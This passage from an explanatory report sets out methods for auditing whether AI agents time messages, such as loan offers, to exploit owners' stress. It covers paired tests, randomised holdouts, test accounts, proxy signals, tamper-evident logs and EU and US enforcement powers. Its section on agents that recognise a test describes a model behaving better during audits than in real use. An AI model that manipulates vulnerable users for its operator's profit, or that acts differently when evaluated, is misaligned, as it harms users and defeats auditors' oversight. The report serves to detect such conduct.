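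The auditor therefore has to compare different kinds of message. Counting all messages together would give 176 for stressed owners and 164 for calm ones, a small difference that hides the extra loan offers. Testing loan offers alone would not show whether the agent sends worried people more messages in general or more sales offers in particular. In this example, stress raises loan offers by about half and notes about the extension by less than a third, so the agent reacts more strongly to stress when its maker gets paid.

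An operator could describe a loan offer as help, since some owners do need a loan. Before running the test, the auditor should sort the messages by who profits from them and decide which differences would be acceptable.

People who are likely to be targeted can suggest which facts an auditor should vary. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical free chatbot that shows advertisements based on intimate conversations. They pointed out that it could show casino promotions to users who mention a gambling problem and steer users who discuss debt towards predatory financial products. The workshop identified risks worth testing but did not measure how often they occur.

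### Withholding messages at random

An auditor can't tell from the log or a paired test how the timing of messages affects people. The owners in a paired test are invented, so they never have to repay a loan. To measure the effect, the operator has to run a holdout in live use, withholding or delaying some messages at random.

Once the agent has decided to send loan offers to worried owners, an auditor could have the operator delay a random half of the offers until 09:00 the next day. Nobody gets an extra offer, but anyone who needs the money that evening has to ask for it. If 30 of 100 people accept an immediate offer and 12 of 100 accept a delayed one, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in 1,000 tests. Reliably detecting a difference between 14 and 12 in 100 would take about 4,400 people in each group. This kind of holdout test, like a micro-randomised trial, does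 not suit rare warnings.

Large platforms could easily run such experiments. In a workshop summarised in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), experts from 15 online platforms estimated that a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year. Meta has already dropped Instagram notifications at random to measure their effect on visits.

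Most such experiments last two weeks or less, which can mislead an auditor. In an experiment that ran for more than a year, Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications. The people affected at first spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group, but after a year they spent more. At Pinterest, a change to the badge on the app's icon raised daily use by 7 per cent soon after launch but by 2.5 per cent in the long run.

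Participants in the workshop thought complete reversals like Facebook's were rare. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with those based on two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. But these studies measured use of the product. Regret or growing debt may take longer to appear, and companies have had less reason to look for them. An auditor should therefore choose the outcome and the length of the experiment in advance. Otherwise, the operator could run many experiments and present the most favourable one.

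### Test accounts

Auditors can also open accounts, behave like ordinary users and record what arrives, without the operator's cooperation. De Freitas and colleagues did this in their study of goodbyes, and their two coders agreed almost perfectly about which replies were manipulative. The researchers used new accounts or fresh chats so that the app would not remember earlier conversations. This made the results comparable but meant they could not detect an app that learns over months when a particular user is weakest.

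In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues tested how five companion apps respond when a user stays away. In November 2025 they installed the apps on factory-reset phones and recorded any notifications after 4 and 25 hours without use. All five used "playing by appointment", a technique that pushes people to return at regular times. Some gave daily rewards, while others expressed worry about the user's absence or sent notifications. Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications.

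These short tests can show that an app prompts people to return, but not whether it chooses lonely moments to do it. Testing for that would require pairs of accounts that differ in how lonely the user seems, and far longer observation. Even if an account received no messages for 60 nights, the app could still be sending them on up to about 5 per cent of nights. The auditor may also be unable to tell whether a message came from a person or an AI character. Linky lets people write to one another, and Rauh and colleagues could not clearly distinguish notifications from human users from those sent by AI characters.

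Realistic test accounts take work to set up. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave each account an American internet address, language and time zone, and used a language model to predict how its user would react to videos. Platforms also try to remove automated accounts. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five accounts near the end of one audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy the bans came so fast that the researchers could not run the audit. They suspected that the bans were caused by their internet addresses, some of which were not in the country the provider had stated. In an audit of quiet hours, an address in the wrong country could make a message sent at 15:00 look like one sent at 02:00.

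*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study of Twitter, notes that test accounts give researchers precise control but that the results may not hold for real people. An auditor could instead recruit volunteers who let it record the notifications on their phones.

### Signals that stand in for stress

An agent can respond to its owner's stress even if the word "stress" appears nowhere in its records. It can use the hour, typing speed, a run of declined payments or repeated visits to a banking app as proxies for stress. A paired test that varies only what the owner writes to a friend would miss the agent's response to any of these signals.

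The auditor can run a separate set of pairs for each likely substitute, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 signals and the usual threshold of 0.05, an innocent agent would fail one test on average. Dividing the threshold by 20 to correct for this gives 0.0025, and the loan result of 0.005 would no longer count as significant, so testing many signals requires more pairs.

The effect of the hour is especially hard to audit, because a good agent should behave differently at 02:00. Comparing kinds of message helps. If parcel updates almost stop at night while loan offers continue, the agent is not simply letting people sleep.

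An auditor could ask volunteers to rate their stress several times a day and then check whether paid offers arrive mostly when stress is high. This works whatever signal the agent uses, including substitutes for stress that nobody thought of, but it shows only an association, and few people would keep answering for long.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises an audit may behave better than usual. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce emissions only during them. A language model might do something similar without anyone having planned it. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that strong models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, although not as well as people could. This does not prove that the models would send fewer loan offers during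 a test.

An auditor can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by building pairs of test cases from real situations, with the owners' permission, so that the two cases differ by one fact. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with the log of its real behaviour. If the agent offers loans to 15 per cent of worried owners in tests but to 30 per cent in similar real situations, then either it recognises the tests or the tests leave out something that affects its decisions. The auditor should investigate both possibilities before declaring the agent safe.

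### Who keeps the log, and what it reveals

The operator holds the log and may have reason to leave things out, so an auditor can check it against the messages that test accounts received. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) similarly compared the TikTok and Instagram posts that test accounts had seen with what the companies' research interfaces returned months later. Some of the gaps arose because users or moderators had removed posts in the meantime, so an auditor should collect both records at about the same time.

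Operators could also send the auditor a daily fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing an old entry would change the code, so the auditor could detect later edits but not events the operator never logged. A log is also of little use if nobody acts on it promptly, as happened with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

A complete log would be dangerous because it would show when a person was frightened, short of money or awake at night. Thieves could steal it, and the operator could use it to sell more loans. It would also cover people who never chose the agent, such as its owner's sister. The operator should therefore log only signals that the agent already uses. A duty to record everyone's stress would encourage the operator to start measuring it.

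Auditors can also request less personal data. Paired tests need no real owner's data, and a holdout needs only each person's group and outcome. To check the log, the auditor could send queries for the operator to run and receive only totals, but would have to trust the operator to run them honestly. Deleting detailed log entries after six months would limit the harm from a leak but prevent an auditor from finding patterns that take a year to emerge.

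### Who can compel an audit in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act provides the strongest powers for this purpose. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data about risks. The European Commission can demand documents and access to databases and algorithms. In October 2025, however, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data, according to European Interest's *Commission: Meta and TikTok had violated EU Digital Services Act*.

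The European Commission has dealt with timing as part of addictive design. Its preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 named push notifications, endless scrolling and autoplay. In July it reached the same preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, and said that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In both cases, its example remedies include screen breaks but no limit on when a platform may send notifications.

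In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* also attributed the harm of TikTok's main video feed to endless, repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. An auditor of an agent's timing needs to reason the same way, because the harm lies in the pattern of contact.

None of these findings is final. Meta can examine the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission can then impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". He adds that TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped for turnover of up to 186 billion dollars in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about 11 billion dollars.

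These duties probably don't cover a personal assistant that writes only to its owner, because it does not spread content to the public. The AI Act is more likely to apply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. If the same company makes both the model and the assistant, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the assistant too, which matters because a test of the model alone would leave out the timer, the gate and the quiet hours.

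The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not for ordinary assistants. The Commission could examine the loan offers under the ban on manipulation, but it would have to show significant harm. It has not announced a case about when an agent contacts people.

### Who can compel an audit in the United States

State attorneys general can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, demand documents and testimony, and sue. They have already challenged the timing of notifications. Thirty-three states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging among other things that constant alerts drew teenagers back to its apps. New York sued TikTok in 2024, alleging that round-the-clock notifications and other features harm young users' sleep. Both cases concern social media, and neither establishes a standard for AI agents. In September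 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement.

Washington State has a more specific rule against prompting minors to return to a companion chatbot for emotional support. Mondaq reports that a breach counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law, and the law firm Hunton adds that individuals can sue. A lawsuit could force an operator to hand over its logs. Oregon has similar restrictions on manipulative techniques, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm.

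An auditor could look for breaches of the Washington rule without access to any logs. They would register a test account for a fictional 14-year-old, talk to the chatbot about being lonely, leave the phone alone for a day and record whether the chatbot asked the user to come back.
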